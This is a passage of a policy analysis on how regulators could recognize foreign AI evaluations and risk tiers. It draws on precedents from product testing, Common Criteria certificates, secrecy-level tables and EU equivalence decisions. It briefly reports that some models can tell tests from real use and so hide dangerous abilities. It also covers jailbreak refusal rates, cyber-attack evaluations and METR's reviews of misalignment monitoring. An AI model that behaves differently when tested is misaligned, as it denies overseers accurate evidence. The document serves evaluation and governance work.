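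Similar rules would not have been enough if the regulator had no reason to cooperate. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that separate agencies negotiated the American side of each annex, while the European side was coordinated by one part of the Commission with long experience of combining safety with free trade. American trade officials could sign the electrical annex, but they could not make OSHA approve a laboratory. The annex said only that OSHA "will consider" the changes to regulations and legislation that recognition might need. The Commission learned from this that "political agreements cannot guarantee" that an independent agency will carry them out.

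The law can also limit which decisions a regulator may hand over. According to the consumer groups' paper, EU regulators conceded that mutual recognition should never apply to product approvals, because that would impermissibly transfer public authority to foreign regulators or private bodies. The medicines annex stays within this limit, since the FDA can rely on a French inspector's report about a factory but still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine made there.

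The gains were uneven too. Telecoms equipment made up about 23 percent of American exports in the five main sectors but only 12 percent of European exports, so the EU added three sectors where its own companies were strong. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito found that the problems accumulated in those three sectors. In electrical goods, American companies could already sell easily in Europe, and some saw OSHA's approval system as protection against foreign competitors. Nicolaidis and Shaffer found that no American group pressed OSHA to carry out the annex.

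Building confidence takes a lot of work, and the savings may be small. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that regulatory barriers added 21.5 percent to the cost of American goods sold in Europe and 25.4 percent in the other direction. They think duplicate testing and certification probably accounted for only a few percentage points of that added cost. Japan decided that such agreements were too expensive to maintain and approved foreign laboratories on its own in some sectors, but it had recognized only seven.

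In the electrical and device annexes, regulators would have done most of the work while exporters received most of the benefit. The 2017 medicines annex also benefited regulators, because each inspection they skipped freed their inspectors to visit another factory. This may be the most important difference between the annexes that failed and the one that recovered, although the pilot projects and the narrower question put to the FDA probably also helped.

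### What carries over to AI testing

AI regulators could copy the separation between tests and rules by having foreign institutes test models against the recognizing regulator's own requirements. The medicines annex suggests starting with a few evaluators, watching them work before relying on them, and choosing tests that the regulator's own staff would otherwise have to run. Judging evaluators' competence would be harder in AI. Telecoms laboratories worked to detailed standards, and factory inspectors could visit the same plant together and compare their reports. Many dangerous AI abilities have no agreed test with a known right answer, so two evaluators could disagree and no one could show which was mistaken. Errors would also be harder to correct. If a European laboratory wrongly certified a telephone, the FCC could order it off the market, but no regulator can recall a model's weights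 once people have downloaded them. An AI regulator would therefore need more confidence in a foreign evaluator than the FCC needed in a foreign laboratory, but would have less evidence of the evaluator's competence.

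## Relying on another party's AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government, tests models from rival American companies on the same simulated computer networks. In principle, OpenAI, Anthropic or a foreign regulator could use its results to decide which tier a model belongs in, much as the FCC used a European laboratory's report on a telephone. But while a telephone behaves much the same in any competent laboratory, an AI model's score depends on which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers worked to draw out its ability.

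### The settings that have to match

"The Last Ones", one of AISI's networks, simulates a company that a model has to take over in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions had the same name, so anyone who classified the model from the April result would have underestimated the newer version.

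"Safeguards off" can also mean more than one thing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. Without its system-level guardrails, it responded to 2 percent, presumably because the model itself still refused most requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, responded to 95 percent. An evaluator who received GPT-5.6 Sol with only the system-level guardrails removed would have measured mostly refusals.

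OpenAI's capability tiers call for tests with safeguards off, while xAI's limit on answers calls for tests with safeguards on. Results with safeguards on also depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI reports that when its testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of disallowed cyber requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent.

The computing budget matters because a model that can process more tokens can try more approaches. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, the software through which a model runs commands and keeps track of its work. This setup lets AISI compare models over time but understates what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its usual measure, the length of task a model can reliably complete. On the simulated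 networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million. A developer that has promised full elicitation could not treat a failure under the 2.5 million cap as proof that a model is safe.

Evaluations with the same name can use different tasks and scaffolds. Anterola and colleagues list a score of 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, but OpenAI used only part of the benchmark and its own scaffold. In a public study, the best result on all 1,507 tasks was about 20 percent. Newer models probably explain some of the gap, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

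Evaluators also have to decide how to score a refusal, which could come from a capable model or an incapable one. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. If a model solved 50 of 100 tasks, refused 20 and failed 30, OpenAI would score it 70, while an evaluator who counted refusals as failures would score it 50. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible because it risks overstating an ability rather than missing one.

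Government institutes met similar problems in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Small differences in method could change the results, as could techniques that reduce the computing power needed to run a model. These institutes were cooperating, could all run the model, and were testing harmless abilities. A regulator that sees only another country's published score for a dangerous ability has much less information for judging that score.

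Most mismatches make a model look weaker than it is. An old checkpoint, a small budget, a simple scaffold or a model that refuses can all lower the score. Some models can also tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected, as Bengio and colleagues warn. A model that succeeds despite these handicaps has shown an ability that matters under any framework that covers it, whereas a failure may reflect the test more than the model. A regulator can therefore accept a foreign finding that a model is dangerous more readily than a finding that it is safe. But developers would benefit most from recognition of safety findings, because it would spare them further tests and safeguards.

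### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

In their comparison of models released in April 2026, Anterola and colleagues record that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Published results for the two models vary:

| Model | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | AISI's later report |
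| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | OpenAI's system card, as cited by Anterola and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI's later report |

The April results were therefore 2 and 3, and both models completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Even the gap between 2 and 6 could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in six (Fisher's exact test).

The companies nevertheless handled their models very differently. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity under its framework, which permits the release of High models once safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber tier to apply to Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organizations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. This was arguably stricter than High requires, but Anthropic's policy did not require it, so a competitor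 could not have predicted the restriction from the policy.

A shared test was not enough to place both models in risk tiers. The test, The Last Ones, uses a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders, and the model starts with access to it. A model can reach OpenAI's High tier by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", but AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Google DeepMind or a regulator could have used the results to show that both models were dangerous to poorly protected companies, but would have needed other evidence to place them in OpenAI's High tier.

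### Biological classifications

For biological weapons, developers lack even an imperfect shared test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold. That August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the company's threshold.

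These classifications don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was the least dangerous of the three. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because they were uncertain, while Google DeepMind applied a threshold based on added harm. A regulator that accepted all three decisions would apply two, perhaps three, standards of evidence.

Anthropic's more recent ratings, published in August in its *Risk Report* (2026), assess how much risk remains with the company's safeguards in place, whereas OpenAI's "High" rating describes what a model can do without safeguards. The same model could therefore be "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's without the two ratings conflicting.

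Anthropic rated none of its risks above "low" but retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings. Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. Anyone who recognized Anthropic's tier during those months would have been relying on partly missing protection. Tests of the model's abilities could not have revealed the gap, because it was in the safeguards.

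### The British tests of Astra

AISI came much closer to judging a company's tier when it tested OpenAI's Astra models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and that it would work with government agencies to test the model. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early September OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, after the model found zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

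AISI built a weak path into its earlier networks for models to find, but it did not deliberately put one in its new network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the network and worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could discover and exploit an attack path by themselves. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

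| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tier | High | Critical | Critical |
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | None | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its networks before.

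The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no security team to notice an intruder, and because a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not mean anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. Mismatches usually make a model look weaker, but the setup error had the opposite effect. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures suggest that the network was still not easy, but another regulator would want the test repeated without the error.

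AISI said its test results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This resembles a state recognizing a developer's tier, because a government body tested a company's models against the company's own threshold and publicly agreed with its classification. A regulator elsewhere could cite that agreement without trusting OpenAI's internal tests.

However, AISI agreed only that the models had the ability. A tier also includes safeguards, and AISI tested the models without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The agreement also had no legal effect. AISI is a research organization, so it was not accepting OpenAI's tier in place of a British requirement.

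The test also covers only part of what OpenAI means by Critical. Beating a single simulated network is better evidence that a model can attack a hardened target by itself than that it can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The security company Irregular also found gains when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. OpenAI's wording leaves room to argue about whether a model that beats AISI's hardest network every time but fails every Elite challenge belongs in the top tier, because "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation.

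AISI was also confirming a classification that was already the strictest available. Recognition would be harder if a developer rated its model below Critical and a government institute disagreed, or if the developer wanted the institute to confirm the lower rating. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which is consistent with OpenAI's High rating. But it might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better scaffold, so the failures cannot prove that the rating is right.

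Finally, AISI can compare companies only if they give it access. OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, before the public launch, and AISI expects to test other companies' models. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Martino Lena. Until AISI runs Zero Energy on another company's model, nobody can use it to check whether that company's tier marks the same point as OpenAI's Critical. By then the test may be too easy to separate the best models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

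### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

Under the transatlantic agreement, governments nominated testing laboratories and vouched for their competence. The EU has begun to develop criteria for AI evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, its AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations at a workshop in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications, meaning expertise in the danger they are testing for and the skills to run evaluations, and on their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

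Participants asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the scoring of financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may change. If other governments adopted similar scores, they could accept each other's evaluators without accepting each other's tiers. But the scores would apply to organizations, and a highly rated evaluator could still test an old checkpoint on a small budget. A recognizing party would therefore also need to set conditions for each test.

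Independence can also conflict with access. Since 15 October, six people from METR have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic has given them hardware and office space. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. An evaluator that works on a company's premises with its equipment might lose points for operational independence, but one that stays outside may have to judge the company from documents the company chooses to share.

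### What outside reviewers can see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the reports leave out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

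METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign regulator with only the public version would have seen the same "low" rating and might have credited it to safeguards that METR doubted.

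If a model is rated safe because it can't do much harm, that rating may not hold for the next, more capable model, whereas good monitoring might continue to protect people. Two parties could therefore agree on a rating today but disagree about how long it should last.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research also reached less reassuring conclusions than Anthropic's. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much wider access for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had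 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different view.

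Another regulator that relied on this assessment would have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. Under the medicines annex, by contrast, the FDA can read a French inspector's report on a factory and ask for another inspection if the report is inadequate. AI regulators could do something similar by exchanging unredacted evaluations in confidence, which would let officials examine the evidence while protecting Anthropic's secrets from rivals. Without such an exchange, a regulator could accept METR's conclusion that the risk was low, but it could not determine for itself whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold, which would be the most important question for a regulator whose own tier began at that point.

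## Matching graded levels across national schemes

Under the EU-US agreement, a laboratory only had to decide whether a telephone met the rules. AI risk frameworks have several tiers, so a regulator that trusts a foreign evaluation still has to work out which of its own tiers matches the foreign one. Governments already match graded levels in two areas, the security of computer products and the protection of secret documents.

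### Security certificates for computer products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. The manufacturer describes the threats its product should resist, an independent laboratory checks the product against that description, and a certification body, traditionally a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

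Each certificate usually carries one of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The level shows how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a higher level does not mean the product resists more threats. In the standard, EAL4 means "methodically designed, tested and reviewed" and EAL7 means "formally verified design and tested". A firewall and a smart card can both reach EAL4 while resisting quite different attacks. Comparing two products fairly requires evaluating both against the same protection profile, a standard set of security requirements for one type of product.

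Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept each other's certificates. The arrangement had 36 members by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, but only 18 national schemes were issuing certificates in March 2023, and the other members only accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019, partly because few British developers and buyers wanted them, but still accepts those from other countries. A similar arrangement for AI could include the many governments that cannot test frontier models themselves.

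A certificate covers only the version and configuration that the laboratory tested. Under the same rule, AISI's first result for Claude Mythos Preview would not have covered the newer checkpoint. Certificates expire after five years unless the certification body extends them, and five years would be far too long for an AI model.

### The 2014 cut

Under the original 2000 arrangement, members recognized certificates up to EAL4. In September 2012 their management committee agreed to lower the limit to EAL2, except where evaluators followed a "collaborative" protection profile written jointly by governments, manufacturers and laboratories. According to Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all members agreed that such profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the EAL2 limit.

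The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014, with a three-year transition for products already under evaluation. Even a collaborative profile normally stops at EAL2. *International Agreements*, a summary by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that a profile can go up to EAL4 only if its authors show that the work is objective enough for every national scheme to do.

Other members still recognize a certificate above the limit, but they treat it as EAL2 if it has no collaborative profile, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, which lets data pass in only one direction, has a Dutch certificate at EAL7, but the arrangement obliges other members to recognize it only at EAL2.

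The members therefore reduced what they would accept from each other without lowering their own standards. AI regulators could do the same by accepting foreign results only on tests that every institute can repeat. Each regulator would decide for itself whether a model had reached a tier like OpenAI's Critical, because that decision takes much more judgement.

### The deeper European arrangement

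A smaller group of European governments continued to recognize EAL4. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) is open only to government bodies from the EU and the European Free Trade Association, and ten countries signed it. Its members also recognize levels up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices, and for hardware in a tamper-resistant casing, such as payment terminals. An attacker can often get hold of a smart card and take it apart, so evaluators need special equipment and methods. The members wrote common guides to these attacks, and evaluators must follow most of them.

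A new certification body needs unanimous approval from existing members, after experts from other countries have observed it carry out a real certification. The members then aim to reassess each body at least every five years.

To be recognized above EAL4, a body must have been approved at the ordinary level for more than a year and have issued at least three recognized certificates. It then goes through the observed certification again for the specific product type. The committee can also inspect the body's laboratories and have the body look for weaknesses in products the committee chooses. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain qualified for smart cards from the start, and Spain qualified later. AI institutes could test a newcomer similarly, by giving it an older model that several of them had already evaluated and checking whether the newcomer could draw out the same abilities.

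A country can still refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its laws, particularly if the product would protect classified information. The refusal applies only to that use, so a defence ministry could reject a smart card that the country's banks had to accept as certified. A government could likewise accept a foreign AI risk tier for public products but run its own evaluation before its armed forces use the model.

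The governments that trusted each other most have since harmonized, as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) replaced recognition among EU members with a single scheme. The old national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by atsec, a product evaluation company. Countries outside the EU will need an agreement with it to have the certificates they issue under the new scheme recognized there. For the higher of the scheme's two levels, they must also accept checks equivalent to those that EU certification bodies make on each other.

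### Secrecy levels

Governments grade secret documents by the harm that disclosure would cause. The EU has four levels: TOP SECRET for exceptionally grave harm, SECRET for serious harm, CONFIDENTIAL for harm, and RESTRICTED for information whose disclosure would be disadvantageous. When one government sends a document to another, the recipient needs to know which of its own rules to apply. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 14 April 2014 amending Decision 2013/488/EU* (2014) has a table pairing the EU's levels with those of each member state.

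The table shows that the same name can mean different levels in different countries. Spain's "Reservado" corresponds to EU SECRET, but Portugal's "Reservado" corresponds to EU RESTRICTED, two levels lower. A Romanian document marked "Secret" corresponds to EU CONFIDENTIAL. Two AI developers could likewise use "High" for very different dangers.

Some countries have no matching level. France and Belgium had no national equivalent of RESTRICTED, so they committed to protecting EU documents at that level at least as strictly as the EU's own rules required.

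In 2014, Britain replaced its six classification levels with three: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. About 90 percent of government business falls under OFFICIAL, according to the UK government's *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications*, and officials mark the more sensitive part of it OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The new scheme had no CONFIDENTIAL level, but Britain still received documents marked EU CONFIDENTIAL, which it undertook to protect as UK SECRET, one level up.

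Britain's new OFFICIAL level replaced every level from UNCLASSIFIED to CONFIDENTIAL, according to the trade body ADS's *New government security classification scheme goes live*. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Government Classification Scheme*, some material that officials might once have marked CONFIDENTIAL falls under OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, which the EU table pairs with RESTRICTED. The same report could therefore have matched EU CONFIDENTIAL before the change and EU RESTRICTED after it.

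Britain and Japan dealt with their gaps separately for each direction. In the UK government's *Protocol amending the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2014), signed that October, the top two levels on each side match. Below them, each side protects the other's documents at its next level up:

| Document comes from | Its marking | How the recipient protects it |
|---|---|---|
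| Japan | Hi, the lowest of three levels | As UK SECRET |
| Britain | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | As Hi, unless Britain advises otherwise |

These matches do not work in reverse. Suppose a Japanese official copied a British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE paper into a report and marked the report Hi. If Japan then sent the report to London, Britain would have to protect its own information as SECRET.

A recipient also needs the match to know how to handle the document. Under the UK government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020), people can handle foreign RESTRICTED documents only in a secure facility. They must lock the documents away when not using them and cannot leave them where someone with no need to know might read them. An official who knew only that RESTRICTED was a low level might leave such a document on a desk.

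### Applying the rules to AI tiers

When national scales do not match exactly, governments round secrecy levels up and assurance levels down. Both choices are cautious, because a higher secrecy level means more protection and a higher assurance level means more trust. An AI tier involves both protection and trust, so a regulator that cannot find an exact match should assume the greater danger and credit the developer's tests and safeguards only as far as it can confirm them.

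In an invented example of matching, two developers, A and B, sort their models by the longest cyberattack a model can complete by itself, measured in the hours a human expert would need for it. A has three tiers and B has two.

| Longest attack | A's tier | B's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | None | None |
| 2 to 5 hours | Tier 1 | None |
| 5 to 10 hours | Tier 1 | Lower |
| 10 to 20 hours | Tier 2 | Lower |
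| 20 to 40 hours | Tier 2 | Upper |
| Over 40 hours | Tier 3 | Upper |

If B knows only that a model is in A's Tier 2, the model might manage a 15-hour attack, which B would call Lower, or a 30-hour attack, which B would call Upper. B has to assume Upper. The same reasoning gives every other match:

| Label on the model | What the other developer should assume |
|---|---|
| A: no tier | B: no tier |
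| A: Tier 1 | B: Lower |
| A: Tier 2 or Tier 3 | B: Upper |
| B: no tier | A: Tier 1 |
| B: Lower | A: Tier 2 |
| B: Upper | A: Tier 3 |

The matches never place a more dangerous tier below a less dangerous one, but B can no longer tell A's Tiers 2 and 3 apart. If A halts development only at Tier 3, B's own label doesn't show whether A has stopped. Sweden's civil authorities lose information in the same way by using the single marking "Hemlig" for three EU levels. B could avoid the problem by recording A's original label next to its own.

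Each match also needs a stated direction. A's Tier 1 counts as B's Lower, but the reverse does not hold. B's Lower tier includes models that A's test would put in Tier 2, such as one that could complete a 15-hour attack.

Errors grow when matches are chained. A model that can manage only a 3-hour attack starts in A's Tier 1, but successive matches move it to B's Lower tier, A's Tier 2, B's Upper tier and finally A's Tier 3. The result is far too strict, but safe. Chains are more dangerous if developers accept tiers that are merely close. Suppose they treat two tiers as equivalent when one starts at no more than twice the hours of the other. A could accept B's Upper tier, which starts at 20 hours, as a match for its own Tier 2, which starts at 10. B could then match its Upper tier to a third developer's only tier, which starts at 40. If A relied on B's decision, it would accept a tier that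 starts at four times the hours of its own. A should therefore compare its tiers with the third developer's directly. The EU-US agreement prevented such chains by not extending recognition to third countries.

Rounding up can also make developers pay for unnecessary safeguards. A model that can manage a 3-hour attack needs none under B's own test, but it has to meet B's requirements for Lower if B sees only A's label. Its developer could avoid this by showing B the test result. Under the protocol with Japan, Britain can ask for lighter protection for British information. An AI developer should not be able to make such a request for its own model, but a trusted evaluator could be allowed to.

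The agreement must also specify whose safeguards apply. A government that receives a secret document can lock it away itself, but an AI model usually stays with its developer. If B classifies a model as Upper but A still applies only its own Tier 2 safeguards, B's label adds no protection.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The example works because both developers measure the same ability. Common Criteria members also share their criteria and test methods, and secrecy levels everywhere are based on the harm disclosure would cause, under definitions governments settled long ago. Real AI tiers measure different things. If one model crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and another did the reverse, neither tier would be higher than the other, so a regulator could not round up to the higher tier.

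Tables that match secrecy levels across countries also depend on each government having a reason to label its documents honestly. If Japan marks a document too low, it mainly endangers its own secrets, so Britain can accept the marking without checking it. But an AI developer that puts its model in too low a tier saves money on safeguards, while the public bears most of the added risk. A table of matching AI tiers would therefore need checks like those Common Criteria members make on each other's certificates.

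## Equivalence decisions and their withdrawal

Checks on a foreign tier are useful only if the recognizing party can stop accepting the tier when it fails them. Under the EU-US agreement of 1998, removing a laboratory required giving written reasons and going through a joint committee, and leaving an annex required six months' notice. The EU has a faster procedure for finance and personal data. The European Commission studies a foreign country's rules and decides whether they are equivalent to the EU's. It can make and repeal these decisions without the foreign country's agreement. By July 2019, it had made more than 280 of them in finance, covering more than 30 countries.

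A regulator that accepted an AI developer's tier would probably also have to make a one-sided decision, because it can't make a treaty with a company. Such a decision keeps the recognizing party in control, but that party can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the companies' safety, even after they have organized their business around it.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and pays if either defaults. To protect itself, it collects a deposit, called margin, from the banks and brokers that are its members. Under a 2012 EU law, European banks must hold much more capital against their dealings with a foreign clearing house unless the Commission finds the foreign rules equivalent and the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, recognizes the clearing house.

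The Commission recognized the rules of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore in October 2014, but it did not recognize American rules until March 2016, two and a half years after ESMA delivered its technical advice. The two sides disagreed mainly about margin. For exchange-traded contracts, European rules required enough margin to cover two days of price movements, and clearing houses could offset a member's purchases against its sales. American rules required enough to cover only one day, but clearing houses had to collect it on every customer's position without offsetting one customer against another.

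Suppose a one-day price movement could cost $1 per contract and a two-day movement about $1.41, because price risk grows roughly with the square root of time. One customer of a broker has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 60. The American method collects one-day margin on all 160 contracts, or $160. The European method collects two-day margin on the difference of 40 contracts, or about $57. The American rule was therefore stricter for customers in this case. If the broker had made the same trades for itself, both systems would have offset them, and the American clearing house would have collected $40 and the European one about $57.

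The settlement followed this pattern. The Commission accepted the American treatment of customers, but recognized American clearing houses only if their rulebooks required two days' margin cover for members' own trades. The clearing houses also had to limit sudden margin increases in a crisis and hold enough money to survive the failure of their two largest members. American agricultural contracts were exempt from these conditions. In return, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission let European clearing houses meet many of its requirements by following EU rules. ESMA recognized the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that June.

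Neither government had to change its law, because the conditions applied to the clearing houses. An AI regulator could likewise accept most of the safeguards in a developer's tier and require one more where they fall short. But the clearing-house regulators could calculate where each method collected less, and regulators can't yet make a similar comparison for most AI safeguards.

### Swiss shares and credit ratings

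Since January 2018, EU law has required European investment firms to trade many shares on EU exchanges or on foreign exchanges the Commission has found equivalent. In December 2017, the Commission recognized American, Australian and Hong Kong exchanges with no end date, but Swiss exchanges for only one year. The Swiss decision itself tied any extension to progress on a broader agreement about how Switzerland would apply EU law. The Commission extended the decision by six months. The Swiss government still had not signed the agreement by 30 June 2019, and the Commission let the decision lapse that day without finding that Swiss supervision had become worse.

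Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure, and from 1 July 2019 it banned EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. The EU rule did not cover shares that firms traded only occasionally in the EU, so the Swiss government reasoned that European firms would be free to buy Swiss shares in Zurich once trading on EU exchanges had stopped. Trading moved to Zurich, and the EU narrowed the rule to European shares in 2024. The withdrawal put little pressure on Switzerland, which abandoned the talks in 2021. It also showed other countries that the EU might use an equivalence decision as a bargaining tool.

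A month after the Swiss decision lapsed, the Commission repealed its equivalence decisions on credit rating agencies in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, its first repeals of this kind. The EU had tightened its own rules in 2013, and from June 2018 foreign rules had to meet the higher standard. The five countries had not relaxed theirs. The Commission kept its decisions on Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. An AI regulator that raised its own standard would also have to review every tier it had already accepted, even if no developer had changed anything.

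### Safe Harbor and its successors

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000, the Commission accepted a scheme called Safe Harbor, in which American companies publicly promised to follow a list of privacy principles and the Federal Trade Commission could punish those that broke the promise. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained that Facebook's transfers exposed Europeans' data to that surveillance.

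The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor decision in October 2015. It held that "adequate" protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The foreign country can use different methods, but they have to work in practice. Under Safe Harbor, the privacy principles gave way whenever they conflicted with American national security or law enforcement. The Commission had made no finding that American law limited such access or gave Europeans a legal remedy against it. The Court saw no need to examine the principles. The decision would have been invalid even if every company in the scheme had kept its promises, because the flaw lay in surveillance law outside the scheme.

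The Privacy Shield of 2016 placed stricter duties on companies and added an American official, the Ombudsperson, to handle complaints about surveillance. In July 2020, the Court struck it down too. It found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the Ombudsperson could not give binding orders to intelligence agencies. The Court allowed no transition period, so more than 5,000 companies immediately lost their legal basis for transfers.

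The US changed its surveillance rules before the Commission approved the present scheme, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. In October 2022, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a Data Protection Review Court. The Commission followed with a new decision in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. In October 2025, Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier schemes.

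The General Court judged the decision on the facts of July 2023, so its ruling did not settle whether protection was still adequate after January 2025. That month, President Trump removed three members of the American board that oversees surveillance, leaving it without the quorum it needs to act. The Commission has to monitor whether protection remains adequate, and it can suspend the decision. The surveillance limits are also less secure than they would be in a statute, because they are set by an executive order, which a president can rewrite without Congress.

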